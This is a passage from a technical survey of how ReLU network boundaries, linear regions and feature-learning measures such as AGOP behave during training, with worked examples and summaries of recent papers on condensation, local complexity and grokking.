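Pilanci later expressed optimal weights through the training points themselves. It's easy to see why this is possible with one input, where weight decay amounts to a penalty on the total change in slope at the points where units switch on. If we take any network that fits the data and replace its curve between neighbouring examples with a straight line, the slope of each line is the average slope of the old curve over that stretch, so the total change in slope can't increase. Some optimal network therefore has all its boundaries at training examples. In more dimensions, Pilanci uses a formula for vectors perpendicular to sets of training points. The second unit of the hand-worked XOR network has this form, since its line passes through (0, 1) and (1, 0).

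For networks that meet these conditions, a user could identify the examples that determine a unit's boundary. Those examples are more informative than 55,000 coefficients, but this result describes an optimal network, and gradient descent may find a different one. The user also could not tell from the examples on the boundary what the inputs on its active side have in common.

### The inputs that a kernel machine uses

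Recursive feature machines avoid the pre-image problem by ignoring the weight vector and measuring how the output responds to the inputs. Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced them with colleagues. The measurement is the average gradient outer product (AGOP),

M = (1/N) Σₙ ∇f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the average squared effect of a small change in one input. The output is most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For a linear function w·x, the matrix is wwᵀ, which determines the weight vector w up to its sign.

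A plain kernel machine treats all directions in its input space alike. A recursive feature machine adapts by repeating two steps, which *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) sets out:

1. Fit a kernel machine with a kernel such as exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L), starting with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function, usually take its matrix square root, and use the result as the new M.

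Directions that affect the output then count for more in the kernel, and the others count for less.

For example, we can add a third input to XOR that has no effect on the answer, and train on all eight combinations with L = 1. After one round, M is diagonal. If we rescale it so that the entries for the two relevant inputs are 1, the entry for the irrelevant input is 0.46. After each of the next three rounds, with the same rescaling each time, that entry is 0.31, 0.22 and 0.17. A person can see from the diagonal entries which inputs matter, but can't tell that the function is XOR, because the two relevant inputs have equal entries and no interaction term.

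Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole propose that fully connected networks learn features by the same mechanism. *Breaking Data Symmetry* recounts that the AGOP of a network correlates highly with the covariance matrix of its weights throughout training. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) cites a related result that the first-layer weights of a well-trained network reflect the AGOP of a fixed kernel machine trained on the same data. A person can therefore learn something about which inputs a network's first layer emphasises without examining the network itself. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the idea to image patches.

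Recent theory gives some reason to trust the matrix. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) considers targets that depend on only a few input directions. The first kernel fit captures mainly the simplest part of such a target, yet its AGOP already recovers the relevant directions. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) study a simpler, linear version in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*. They prove that the learned matrix stays close to its infinite-data counterpart at every iteration, with an error that shrinks as √(d/n) for n examples and a target matrix of dimension d. In that setting, the matrix reflects mostly signal throughout training.

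The method's results are easiest to read when the inputs already have names. *xRFM* (2025) applies it to tables of data, where an entry of the matrix might refer to a person's age or income. The results are harder to read for images, where a single pixel means little, and in the later layers of a kernel network, where the inputs are themselves learned units.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses recursive feature machines to probe AI models and takes the main eigenvectors of the AGOP as "concept vectors". Such a probe can find a property that depends on several directions, or on a nonlinear combination of them, which a linear probe would miss. But because the user chooses the concept in advance and supplies labelled examples of it, the probe can show where the model represents that concept but not what an unlabelled hyperplane stands for.

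## What can be learned by watching hyperplanes move in shallow networks?

A hyperplane's movements may show how training is going, even if nobody can say what the hyperplane represents. Networks with one hidden layer are best for studying these movements because every hidden unit's boundary is flat in the original input space. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines that a person can watch on a screen.

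### Early animations

Wejchert and Tesauro's *Neural Network Visualization* (1989) animated the weights of small networks as they learned Boolean functions, but did not draw the hidden units' boundaries. One display showed each weight as a triangle whose length gave the weight's size. Another traced each hidden unit's path through weight space, projected into two dimensions. Because a unit's weight vector is perpendicular to its boundary, these paths also roughly show how the boundaries turned.

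In one task, a network with two hidden units had to detect whether six binary inputs were symmetric about the middle. In successful runs, the two units followed either matching or opposite paths. In failed runs, usually one unit followed a normal path while the other diverged from it early in training. Wejchert and Tesauro found that the diverging unit's weights had the wrong signs. Training set these signs early and could not correct them later. They suggested starting the units in the right directions.

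This is close to the debugging that Duan and colleagues hoped for, since the display showed which unit had failed and roughly when. But Wejchert and Tesauro could recognise the failure only because they knew what a successful run looked like. Their ordinary workstation was also too slow to run the animation in real time with more than about 30 weights.

In *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) animated hyperplanes. They recommended watching two-input networks to form hypotheses about learning, then testing the resulting methods on problems with more inputs. They report that the animations led to new algorithms for pruning networks, for transfer from one task to another, and for training on positive examples only. These algorithms are a real benefit, but finding them is different from understanding a particular network. Researchers can find a good algorithm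 by watching an animation that represents larger networks poorly, because they can test the algorithm separately.

Śmieja's *Hyperplane Dynamics as a Means to Understanding Back-Propagation Learning and Network Plasticity* models learning as the movement of hyperplanes, instead of the usual descent on an error landscape. In Śmieja's analogy, the training examples are particles, and forces between them and the hyperplanes determine how the hyperplanes move. For ReLU units, one can calculate exactly how each example pushes a hyperplane.

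### How examples push a boundary

Suppose a network's output is the sum of a·relu(w·x + b) over its hidden units, where a is a unit's output weight. Let eᵢ be the output for example i minus its target. If the loss is the mean squared error over n examples, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a hidden unit by

Δw = −(2ηa/n) Σ eᵢxᵢ and Δb = −(2ηa/n) Σ eᵢ,

where both sums include only the examples on the unit's on side. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derive the same rule for one input, with an extra term for weight decay.

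The part of Δw parallel to w changes the unit's gain, and the perpendicular part turns the boundary. A change in b shifts the boundary without turning it.

With one input, the hyperplane is a single breakpoint at x = −b/w. Take a network with one hidden unit, with a = 1, w = 1 and b = −1, so the breakpoint is at 1. There are three training examples:

| Input x | Target | Output before the step | Output after the step |
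|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.48 |

The error is −1 on all three examples, but the unit is off for the first, which therefore adds nothing to the gradient. The other two give Σ eᵢxᵢ = −5 and Σ eᵢ = −2. With η = 0.03, w rises by 0.10 to 1.10 and b rises by 0.04 to −0.96. The output weight has its own gradient and rises to 1.06. The breakpoint moves from 1 to 0.87, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.58.

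If the unit's slope is 1 when its breakpoint reaches 0, the unit fits both active examples exactly and stops moving. The error at x = −1 is still as large as it was at the start, so training stalls at a loss of ⅓. The loss alone doesn't explain the stall, but the breakpoint's position shows that no unit is on at the example that still has an error.

The movement of a boundary can also mislead. Suppose a unit has w = 1 and b = 1, so its breakpoint is at −1, and its only active example is at x = 2, where the output is too low. A step that adds 0.2 to w and 0.1 to b raises the unit's output there from 3 to 3.5. But because w grows proportionally more than b, the breakpoint moves from −1 to about −0.92, towards the example, which looks as if the unit were about to switch off.

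*GINN* (Darlow, 2018) animates the ReLU boundaries of a network as it learns which points of a picture are black and which are white. The network has three hidden layers, but the boundaries of its first layer are straight lines. In one run, these lines mostly shifted at first, as the biases changed, and turned later. In another, the network failed to reproduce a diamond in the middle of the picture. Darlow could inspect every boundary at every stage of that run and compare it with better runs, but still found it "unclear what goes wrong".

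### Units that turn before the loss falls

The update rule explains why the most important movements can happen while the loss is almost constant. For a unit with one input, let r be the length of the vector (w, b) and θ its direction. With very small training steps and no weight decay, Xu, Lin and colleagues' equations become

da/dt = −2rq, dr/dt = −2aq, dθ/dt = −2(a/r)p.

Here q is the average, over all examples, of the error times the output of a unit with direction θ and length 1. The rate at which q changes with θ is p. If a and r both start 100 times smaller and the errors are the same, a and r change 100 times more slowly, but θ changes at the same speed. Small units therefore turn long before they are large enough to affect the output. Researchers call this early alignment.

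While the network's output is close to zero, each error is about minus the target, so the units hardly affect one another. As Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) review in *Compressive Sensing*, each unit therefore turns towards one of a set of directions that depends only on the training data, and this set often seems to be small. In their illustration, the weight vectors of all the hidden units pointed in just three directions after 3,000 steps of gradient descent.

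The same reasoning applies to XOR with inputs and targets of 0 and 1. At first, only (0, 1) and (1, 0) have errors. Any unit with a positive output weight that is on for at least one of them turns towards w₁ = w₂ and b = 2w₁. Its boundary approaches the line x₁ + x₂ = −2, which lies outside the square, so the unit is on at all four corners. Any number of such units together compute a linear function of the corners, and the best linear fit is ½ at every corner. At that point, the four examples' contributions to each unit's gradient cancel.

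Further progress has to come from units that are on at only some of the corners. Consider a unit with a negative output weight that is on only at (1, 1). It had no gradient at first, because the error there was zero. Now the output at (1, 1) is too high, so the unit's weights start to grow, and it can become something like the AND unit of the hand-worked solution. Early alignment therefore needn't bring the units closer to their final positions, and someone who judged this network by its early boundaries would focus on the wrong units.

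In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) describe a more general tendency, which they call condensation, for units in a layer to gather into groups with similar outputs. In one experiment, they trained 100 ReLU units with one input to fit a function with four breakpoints, starting from weights of about 0.0001. The units first gathered around a few directions, and the number of directions grew as training continued. Units that output zero for every training example never changed direction.

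Condensation makes a shallow network easier to inspect because two ReLU units with the same direction, biases included, are equivalent to one. For any c > 0,

a₁ relu(c(w·x + b)) + a₂ relu(w·x + b) = (ca₁ + a₂) relu(w·x + b).

Replacing each group of perfectly aligned units with a single unit does not change the function. The number of groups is a rough measure of how complicated the function has become, and it can change while the loss curve is flat.

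### Two units that merge and separate

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse one such flat stretch in detail. A fixed "teacher" network adds the outputs of two ReLU units whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. A "student" network with the same design learns to match it. Neither network has biases, and the output weights are always 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student trains on the exact average error instead of a finite sample.

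When the starting weights are small, both student units first turn towards the direction halfway between the two teacher units. In high dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to both teacher units, and the signal from their average is much stronger than the signal that distinguishes them. The student units then grow along the halfway direction until they approach a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall.

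For perpendicular teacher units, each student unit has a length of about 0.76 at the saddle. Li and colleagues' formulas imply that the loss has by then fallen from about 0.66 to 0.089, a drop of 87%, while the two student units are still identical. Reducing the loss further requires them to separate. Near the saddle, a small difference between their directions grows exponentially, and it grows twice as fast in the plane of the teacher units as outside it. A small difference between their lengths stays the same.

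The time this takes depends on how different the units were at the start. If the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, and meet some conditions on their signs and sizes, then for perpendicular teacher units the time to separate is about

0.68 ln(1/σ) + ½ ln d + constant.

Multiplying the number of inputs, d, by 100 adds 2.3 units of training time, and making the starting weights ten times smaller adds 1.6. In experiments with random starts, the time also grew roughly in proportion to ln d. Li and colleagues prove that the student eventually matches the teacher from almost every start. In this setting, a plateau with two coinciding boundaries is a normal stage of training, so it makes sense to keep training.

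In Wejchert and Tesauro's symmetry task, however, one form of the finished solution was two matching hidden units, so a viewer would need to know something about the task to tell whether a network with coinciding units had finished training or was only halfway through. The guarantee that waiting will help also holds only in this setting. Most of Theiss and colleagues' two-unit XOR runs missed their target, even though XOR also has a two-unit solution.

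### Predicting when the loss will drop

In one special case, the starting hyperplanes are enough to predict the whole course of training. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies training inputs that have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The hidden units have no biases and very small starting weights. Each unit's output weight starts at the same size as its weight vector and keeps its sign throughout training.

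Each example pushes a unit's weights along its own input vector, so it can't change w·x for any other example. Once an example is on the off side of a unit's hyperplane, it stays there. The starting hyperplanes therefore limit which examples each unit can ever fit.

A unit with a positive output weight turns towards the positive-target examples on its on side, and a unit with a negative output weight does the same for the negative-target examples. Meanwhile, the unit grows exponentially. If all the targets are 1 or −1 and the unit has k such examples out of n, its growth rate is √k/n. A unit of starting size α needs a time of about

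(n/√k) ln(1/α)

to become large enough to affect the output. With 64 examples, this is 16 ln(1/α) for a unit with 16 suitable examples and about 21 ln(1/α) for a unit with nine.

The first unit to finish growing fits all its examples at once, so the loss drops suddenly. Those examples then stop affecting the other units, and recalculating those units' growth rates gives the time of the next drop. Town and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that predicts the sequence of drops without training the network. They tested it on a network with six hidden units and 64 examples in 64 dimensions, and the loss dropped at the predicted times.

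This meets a much higher standard than an animation, because the hyperplanes can be used to predict which unit will fit which examples, and when. But the proof concerns the limit of vanishingly small starting weights and requires the inputs to be mutually perpendicular, which is impossible if there are more examples than input dimensions. Even the four XOR inputs aren't mutually perpendicular. With ordinary data, the gradient from one example can move a unit's hyperplane past another example, so the side an example starts on no longer determines whether the unit can fit it.

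### Boundaries that move after the data fit

A network with many units and large starting weights can fit its training data while its boundaries hardly move. Xu, Lin and colleagues show that weight decay can still cause condensation afterwards. They trained a network with one input and 200 hidden units on four examples from a function with two breakpoints.

The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the units still pointed in widely scattered directions. Until about epoch 16,000, weight decay mainly reduced the size of the units' outputs. The directions then gathered into two tight groups, and by epoch 80,000 the learned function was close to the true one. The most informative part of the run came after the training loss was already low, because the error on new inputs fell long after the network had fitted the training data.

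Weight decay causes this by shrinking the weights, which keeps the network's outputs slightly short of their targets. The remaining errors continue to act on the units. As the weights shrink, these errors grow and strengthen the pull towards particular directions. Once the outputs have stopped changing much, the equations imply that the spread of a group shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the strength of weight decay. Halving λ should therefore double the time this stage takes.

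Xu, Lin and colleagues did not prove that the final directions match those of the true function. In some of their other experiments, the units settled on more directions than the true function had. The number of groups therefore describes the trained network, and it may differ from the number of breakpoints in the process that produced the data.

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for networks with any number of inputs. They study infinitely wide networks trained with weight decay and random noise, in the limit of long training and vanishing noise. If the distribution of the units' weights converges in a suitable sense, the units end up with at most 2P − 1 distinct directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. They call this effective width collapse. Unlike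 the results on early alignment, this result does not require small starting weights or special data.

For the four XOR points, P is 7, so even an infinitely wide network would need at most 13 hidden units. But the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. For 100 points in general position, it is 9,901 in two dimensions and more than 30 trillion in ten. Actual networks may use far fewer directions. In a network with two-dimensional inputs and 1,000 hidden units, Liang and colleagues found that the units gathered around a few directions.

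They also prove that no two final directions have the same pattern of on, off and boundary across the training examples, and that each direction is on for at least one example. A user could therefore identify every remaining unit by the examples it responds to. This rules out some redundant units, though it doesn't explain what each unit means.

The final boundaries needn't pass through any training examples. For two examples at x = −2 and x = 2 with the same target, the only possible breakpoints are at −½ and ½. Weight decay here penalises biases as well as weights, so it discourages boundaries far from the origin, which need a larger bias relative to their weight. The convex results that place boundaries at training examples use a different penalty. The choice of penalty can therefore change where the boundaries end up for the same examples.

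### More inputs and more layers

Nobody can draw the boundaries directly when there are more than three inputs, so Xu, Zhang and Zhou compare weight vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. In a network with one convolutional layer trained on MNIST, the 32 filters showed no grouping at the start. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the filters had gathered around two opposite directions.

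This comparison works for any number of inputs, but it can merge units that do different things. Xu, Zhang and Zhou compare only the nine weights of each filter, not its bias, so their measure would treat the OR and AND units of the hand-worked XOR network as identical, because those units differ only in bias. Including the bias in the vector would separate them, but their similarity would then depend on the choice of origin for the input space.

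Adding layers is a harder problem than adding inputs. Chou and colleagues write that generalisations of early alignment to more than one hidden layer "seem to be widely open". In a shallow network, the training examples stay in place while the hyperplanes move. The inputs to a second hidden layer are the outputs of the first, so they move during training too. An example can therefore cross a second-layer unit's hyperplane even if that unit's weights haven't changed.

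## What happens to the hyperplanes when layers are stacked?

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a second-layer unit's boundary bends in the input space and moves when the first layer changes.

### One boundary in three pieces

Let the first layer have two units, h₁ = relu(x₁) and h₂ = relu(x₂). A unit in the second layer computes relu(h₁ + h₂ − 1), so its boundary is the line h₁ + h₂ = 1. The boundary's position in the input plane depends on which first-layer units are on.

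| Part of the input plane | h₁ + h₂ | Boundary of the second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ | x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ | x₁ = 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | none |

The boundary comes in from the left along x₂ = 1, turns at (0, 1), runs diagonally to (1, 0), then turns straight down along x₁ = 1. Each corner lies on the boundary of a first-layer unit. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) derives the general rule that a deeper unit's boundary changes direction where a unit in an earlier layer switches on.

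Researchers call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, point out that, unlike a true hyperplane, it can close on itself or split into separate pieces. In their example, three first-layer units cut the plane into seven regions, and the boundary of one second-layer unit forms a ring of six segments around the middle region. A boundary can split even with two first-layer units. If h₁ = relu(x₁) and h₂ = relu(−x₁), the single line h₁ + h₂ = 1 becomes two parallel lines in the input plane, x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1.

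### Boundaries that move without their weights changing

If the first unit of the original example is changed to relu(x₁ − 0.5) and the second layer stays the same, the diagonal piece of the second-layer boundary moves to x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and the vertical piece to x₁ = 1.5. At the point (0.6, 0.6), h₁ + h₂ falls from 1.2 to 0.7, which turns the second-layer unit off. Someone watching an animation would see the second-layer boundary move past this point and might conclude that the second-layer unit had learned something, although its weights and bias have not changed.

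A second-layer boundary can change even when the first-layer boundaries stay fixed. Changing the first unit to relu(2x₁) leaves its boundary at x₁ = 0, but the second-layer boundary now follows 2x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0.5. A plot of every boundary in the network would show the second-layer boundary turning, but no change in the first-layer boundaries to explain it.

A user can separate the two layers' effects on the boundary by redrawing it twice, once with the new second-layer weights on the old first layer and once with the old second-layer weights on the new first layer. Here all of the movement would appear in the second drawing and none in the first. When both layers change in the same step, the two movements may not add up to the total, because the boundary depends on products of the two layers' weights.

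Layer-wise training avoids the problem because the layers below a unit no longer change while it trains, so only its own weights can move its boundary. This is an advantage of Duan and colleagues' procedure for anyone who wants to track how hyperplanes move during training, and it applies equally to ordinary ReLU units and kernel machines.

A first-layer boundary can also move without changing the output. The functions relu(relu(x₁) − 1) and relu(relu(x₁ + 0.5) − 1.5) are identical, since both return x₁ − 1 when x₁ is above 1 and zero otherwise. But the first-layer boundary is at 0 in the first network and at −0.5 in the second. The second-layer unit is off at both places, so the difference doesn't affect the output.

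*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* proves that only hidden boundaries have this freedom. Suppose a network has two hidden layers and its weights have no special coincidences. If a second-layer unit is on at any point of a first-layer hyperplane, every other such network of the same design that computes the same function must also have that hyperplane in its first layer. A user should therefore check whether any second-layer unit is on along a first-layer hyperplane before interpreting that hyperplane's movement.

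### How many regions there could be

Together, the boundaries divide the input space into linear regions. Within a region no unit switches on or off, so the network computes a single affine function there (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant).

For one hidden layer with two inputs, the binomial formula for n lines in a plane gives

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions, which grows with the square of the width. With d inputs, it grows roughly as the d-th power of the width.

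Depth can make the number grow exponentially, because a layer can fold the input space so that one later boundary appears in many places. With a single input between 0 and 1, two ReLU units can compute

g(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. This folds the interval in half, since x and 1 − x give the same result. A second-layer unit that switches on at g = ½ therefore has two breakpoints in the input, at ¼ and ¾. If the second layer applies the same fold again, a third-layer unit can have four breakpoints, and so on. Ten layers with two units each produce 1,024 linear pieces, while a single hidden layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21.

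### How many regions trained networks have

Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than this. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to the weights and biases of a folding network of this kind, which destroyed most of the pieces. The folds have to line up precisely, and neither random starting weights nor gradient descent does much to align them.

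Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, however the units are arranged in layers. A typical unit's z does not swing up and down many times along the line, so it crosses zero only a few times. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints instead of multiplying the number already there.

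Gaines and Bi's region counts suggest that this remains true after training. They trained small networks with four inputs to separate artificial clusters of points, then listed every region. The table compares their average counts with the number of regions that the same number of units would make in one hidden layer. That number follows from the binomial formula and is the same for almost all weights.

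| Hidden units | Regions with one hidden layer | Trained deep network | Regions in the deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,517 | two layers of 8 | 2,245 |
| 32 | 41,449 | two layers of 16 | 42,243 |
| 32 | 41,449 | four layers of 8 | 35,767 |
| 64 | 679,121 | four layers of 16 | about 624,000 |

The deep networks had about as many regions as a shallow network with the same number of units would have. For comparison, 32 units have more than 4 billion conceivable combinations of on and off.

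Even so, there are too many regions for a person to inspect. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained on MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick found tens of thousands of regions on a single plane through three training images. Each region's affine function is as easy to write down as any linear model, but a list of all of them would be much longer than the list of weights.

### How the regions fit together

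Gaines and Bi also studied which regions are neighbours, meaning that they share a face. If n lines cut the plane, each line is divided into n segments and each segment borders two regions, so the average region has 2n² / (1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) neighbours. That is about 2.6 for three lines and 3.96 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 4. Gaines and Bi prove a similar limit for bent hyperplanes, where the average number of neighbours with d inputs is at most 2d for almost all weights, whatever the width and depth.

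They also show that getting from any region to any other requires crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces in a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m units each, regardless of the number of inputs. The actual distances were much smaller. In the networks with four layers of 16 units and four inputs, the two farthest regions were only about 76 crossings apart.

These limits apply to trained and random networks alike, so they can't show what a network has learned, but the location of the training data among the regions might. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a data set of Californian house prices, the regions containing training examples tended to have more than 2d neighbours. In the two classification tasks, these regions were also more likely than others to extend to infinity. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its boundaries between the classes, which leaves many examples in the outer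 regions. In the house-price task, where the network has to fit a value at every example, the regions with data were less likely to extend to infinity.

Gaines and Bi do not claim to explain why training examples lie in regions with more neighbours. A simple possibility is that large regions tend to have more faces and are also more likely to contain any given point. For CIFAR-10 and the house prices, the comparison also depends on where the search began, because they stopped it after 8 million regions and then added the regions of 10,000 training examples. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they examined only the last few layers, using a hidden representation of 5 or 10 numbers as the input.

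### Measuring how dense the boundaries are

A user who can't list the regions can still measure how densely the boundaries lie around particular inputs. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, call this density local complexity and estimate it as follows:

1. Choose 25 random directions, all perpendicular to one another, and step a small distance r from the input both ways along each. This gives 50 points around the input.
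2. Compute z for every first-layer unit at all 50 points. Count the units for which z is positive at some points and negative at others, since their hyperplanes must pass between the points.
3. Pass the 50 points through the first layer, repeat the count for the second layer, and continue to the top.

In the three-piece example, with two directions along the axes and r = 0.1, the four points around (0.5, 0.5) all lie on the same side of each first-layer boundary. But h₁ + h₂ − 1 is 0.1 at two of them and −0.1 at the other two, so the count there is 1. Around (2, 2), the count is 0.

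The method requires no labels and is fairly fast. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, measuring 1,000 images took about 28 seconds on one graphics card.

The estimate becomes less reliable in deeper layers because the earlier layers stretch and fold the neighbourhood. For example, around x = ½ with r = 0.3, the two outer points are 0.2 and 0.8, and the fold g maps both to 0.4. A second-layer unit that switches on at g = ½ is off at both points, so the method counts no crossings, even though the unit's boundary crosses the neighbourhood at ¼ and ¾. With r = 0.1, the neighbourhood contains neither crossing, so the count of zero is correct.

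In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Humayun and colleagues found that the distortion of large neighbourhoods grew almost exponentially with depth, while neighbourhoods with r up to 0.014 changed little. They used r = 0.005 in most experiments. On a small network, their estimate also changed during training in the same way as an exact count of regions.

### Three phases of training

Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity during training and found three phases. Local complexity first fell soon after training began, although this phase depended on the starting weights and was sometimes absent. It then rose around both training and test examples, generally until the network fitted the training data. Much later, it fell again.

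The last phase is surprising because the training error was already close to zero. In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, it began after roughly 10,000 steps, or about 2,000 passes through the training data. Exact pictures of a flat slice through three training images showed many of the boundaries gathering around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. In a similar network late in training, two slices near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two slices farther away, equal in area to the first two, contained 32,018 and 33,273.

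Humayun and colleagues connect region migration to grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training data. They also describe a similar delay with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to classify more of these examples correctly after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, it classified them almost as accurately as unaltered images.

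Their explanation is that migration leaves large regions around the training examples. The function is affine within each region, so a small change to an input is less likely to cross a boundary where the network's behaviour changes. The many region boundaries near the decision boundary let the output change sharply between classes.

The timing in Humayun and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, since the late fall in local complexity always came before the delayed improvement. Their results with batch normalisation fit it too. This common technique shifts and rescales each unit's z using the average and spread over a batch of examples, which places boundaries close to the training data. When they added it to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the delayed resistance to adversarial examples either didn't appear or came much later. Random labels, which a network can only memorise,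 also delayed migration.

None of this establishes that migration causes grokking. Batch normalisation changes many other things about training, and something else could both move the boundaries and improve the predictions. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) lists region migration and other changes in the network's internal complexity among several proposed explanations. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) proposes the different cause named in its title. Migration is also not universal. In the ResNet-18 that Humayun and colleagues trained on ImageNet with batch normalisation, local complexity kept rising.

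Monitoring local complexity provides information that the training loss doesn't. A user who saw local complexity start to fall would have a reason to keep training. But users can also test directly whether a network resists adversarial examples, as Humayun and colleagues did throughout training. Local complexity is therefore most useful as an early sign of this resistance, and its reliability would have to be checked for each kind of network.

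### Constant counts and moving boundaries

Hanin and Rolnick had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion five years earlier. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions along lines from the origin through training examples. The count started close to one region per unit and stayed near that value through all 20 passes over the training data. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. They concluded that trained networks are remarkably similar to untrained ones by such measures.

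The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hanin and Rolnick's counts were nearly constant, but the regions still expanded slightly and then contracted, which matches the first fall and the rise that Humayun and colleagues observed. Hanin and Rolnick's runs probably ended before a late migration could begin. They also compared their counts with a theoretical maximum that grows exponentially, which makes even a severalfold change look small.

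Boundaries can also move from one part of a line to another without changing the total number along it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hanin and Rolnick got similar distances when they measured from training examples instead of random points, and Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity eventually fell around random points too.

For monitoring, a count over the whole input space is therefore of little use because it hardly distinguishes a trained network from a random one, but a count around the training data can reveal a late change. As a compromise, *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) counts how many times units switch along a straight segment between two points. Its theory gives the expected behaviour of random networks, which can serve as a baseline, but its conclusions about trained networks come from experiments.

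### Why the density might fall

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, set out to explain the late fall. They define local complexity as the average density of boundaries around the data when one adds a little random noise to the biases. The noise makes the measure less sensitive to the exact position of any one boundary. They show that it is approximately

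Σ E[ ‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x)) ],

where the sum runs over the units that can affect the output at x. The average is over inputs and noise, and ρ is the density of the noisy bias, with z here leaving the bias out. A unit contributes most when its boundary is likely to lie near the input. For a given gap between z and the bias, a steep gradient means that the boundary is closer.

The formula connects local complexity to hidden representations and to robustness. Networks whose hidden representations vary in only a few directions around each input have lower local complexity, as long as the gradients stay bounded. Apart from some correction terms, local complexity also limits how steep the network's output can be on average around the data, and a flatter output makes it harder to find adversarial examples by following the gradient. But this limit also depends on how strongly the later layers amplify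 changes, which can grow during training, so Patel and Montúfar caution that the bound may not fully explain the experiments.

Third, local complexity is connected to the size of the weights. A network that can compute its function with small weights must have low local complexity, so weight decay could reduce local complexity by keeping the weights small. In their experiments, networks trained with stronger weight decay typically ended with lower local complexity. Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay lowered the peak in local complexity, which left less to lose in the late fall. Their finding that it could also delay or remove that fall therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the connection with small weights.

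Neither paper explains why migration happens so late. Humayun and colleagues point out that a network benefits from boundaries near the decision boundary, where the function has to change direction, but this would also be true early in training. Patel and Montúfar describe the movement of linear regions as an unsolved theoretical problem even in shallow networks.

In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer in which only the biases train. As long as no unit switches on or off at a training example, training is an ordinary least-squares problem. They show that the fraction of units that switch approaches zero as the network becomes wider. This makes the training of very wide networks easier to predict, but it excludes the kind of large reorganisation that Humayun and colleagues observed.

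### Do the regions mean anything?

Local complexity measures how many boundaries there are but doesn't describe what they separate. Black and colleagues tried to use the regions to work out what a network represents. They call their approach the polytope lens, after the geometric name for regions with flat sides.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes an alternative to single units, which are often polysemantic, and to directions in the space of hidden representations, which don't always keep their meaning when scaled. In one example, scaling up a hidden representation of a cougar made InceptionV1 classify it as a cheetah. This can happen in a ReLU network because scaling can push a representation across boundaries in later layers. Apart from the effect of biases, it couldn't change which class has the highest score in a purely linear network.

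Black and colleagues label each region with a list of ones and zeros that records which units in the later layers are on. Neighbouring regions differ in one entry, so the network usually transforms their inputs in similar ways. A meaningful feature might therefore correspond to a group of neighbouring regions. Black and colleagues derive three predictions from this idea.

The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning. To test this, they used a standard clustering method to group nearby hidden representations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most of the groups had a recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Groups based only on the lists of ones and zeros also made sense. One from GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and another contained terms for groups of patients in medical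 trials.

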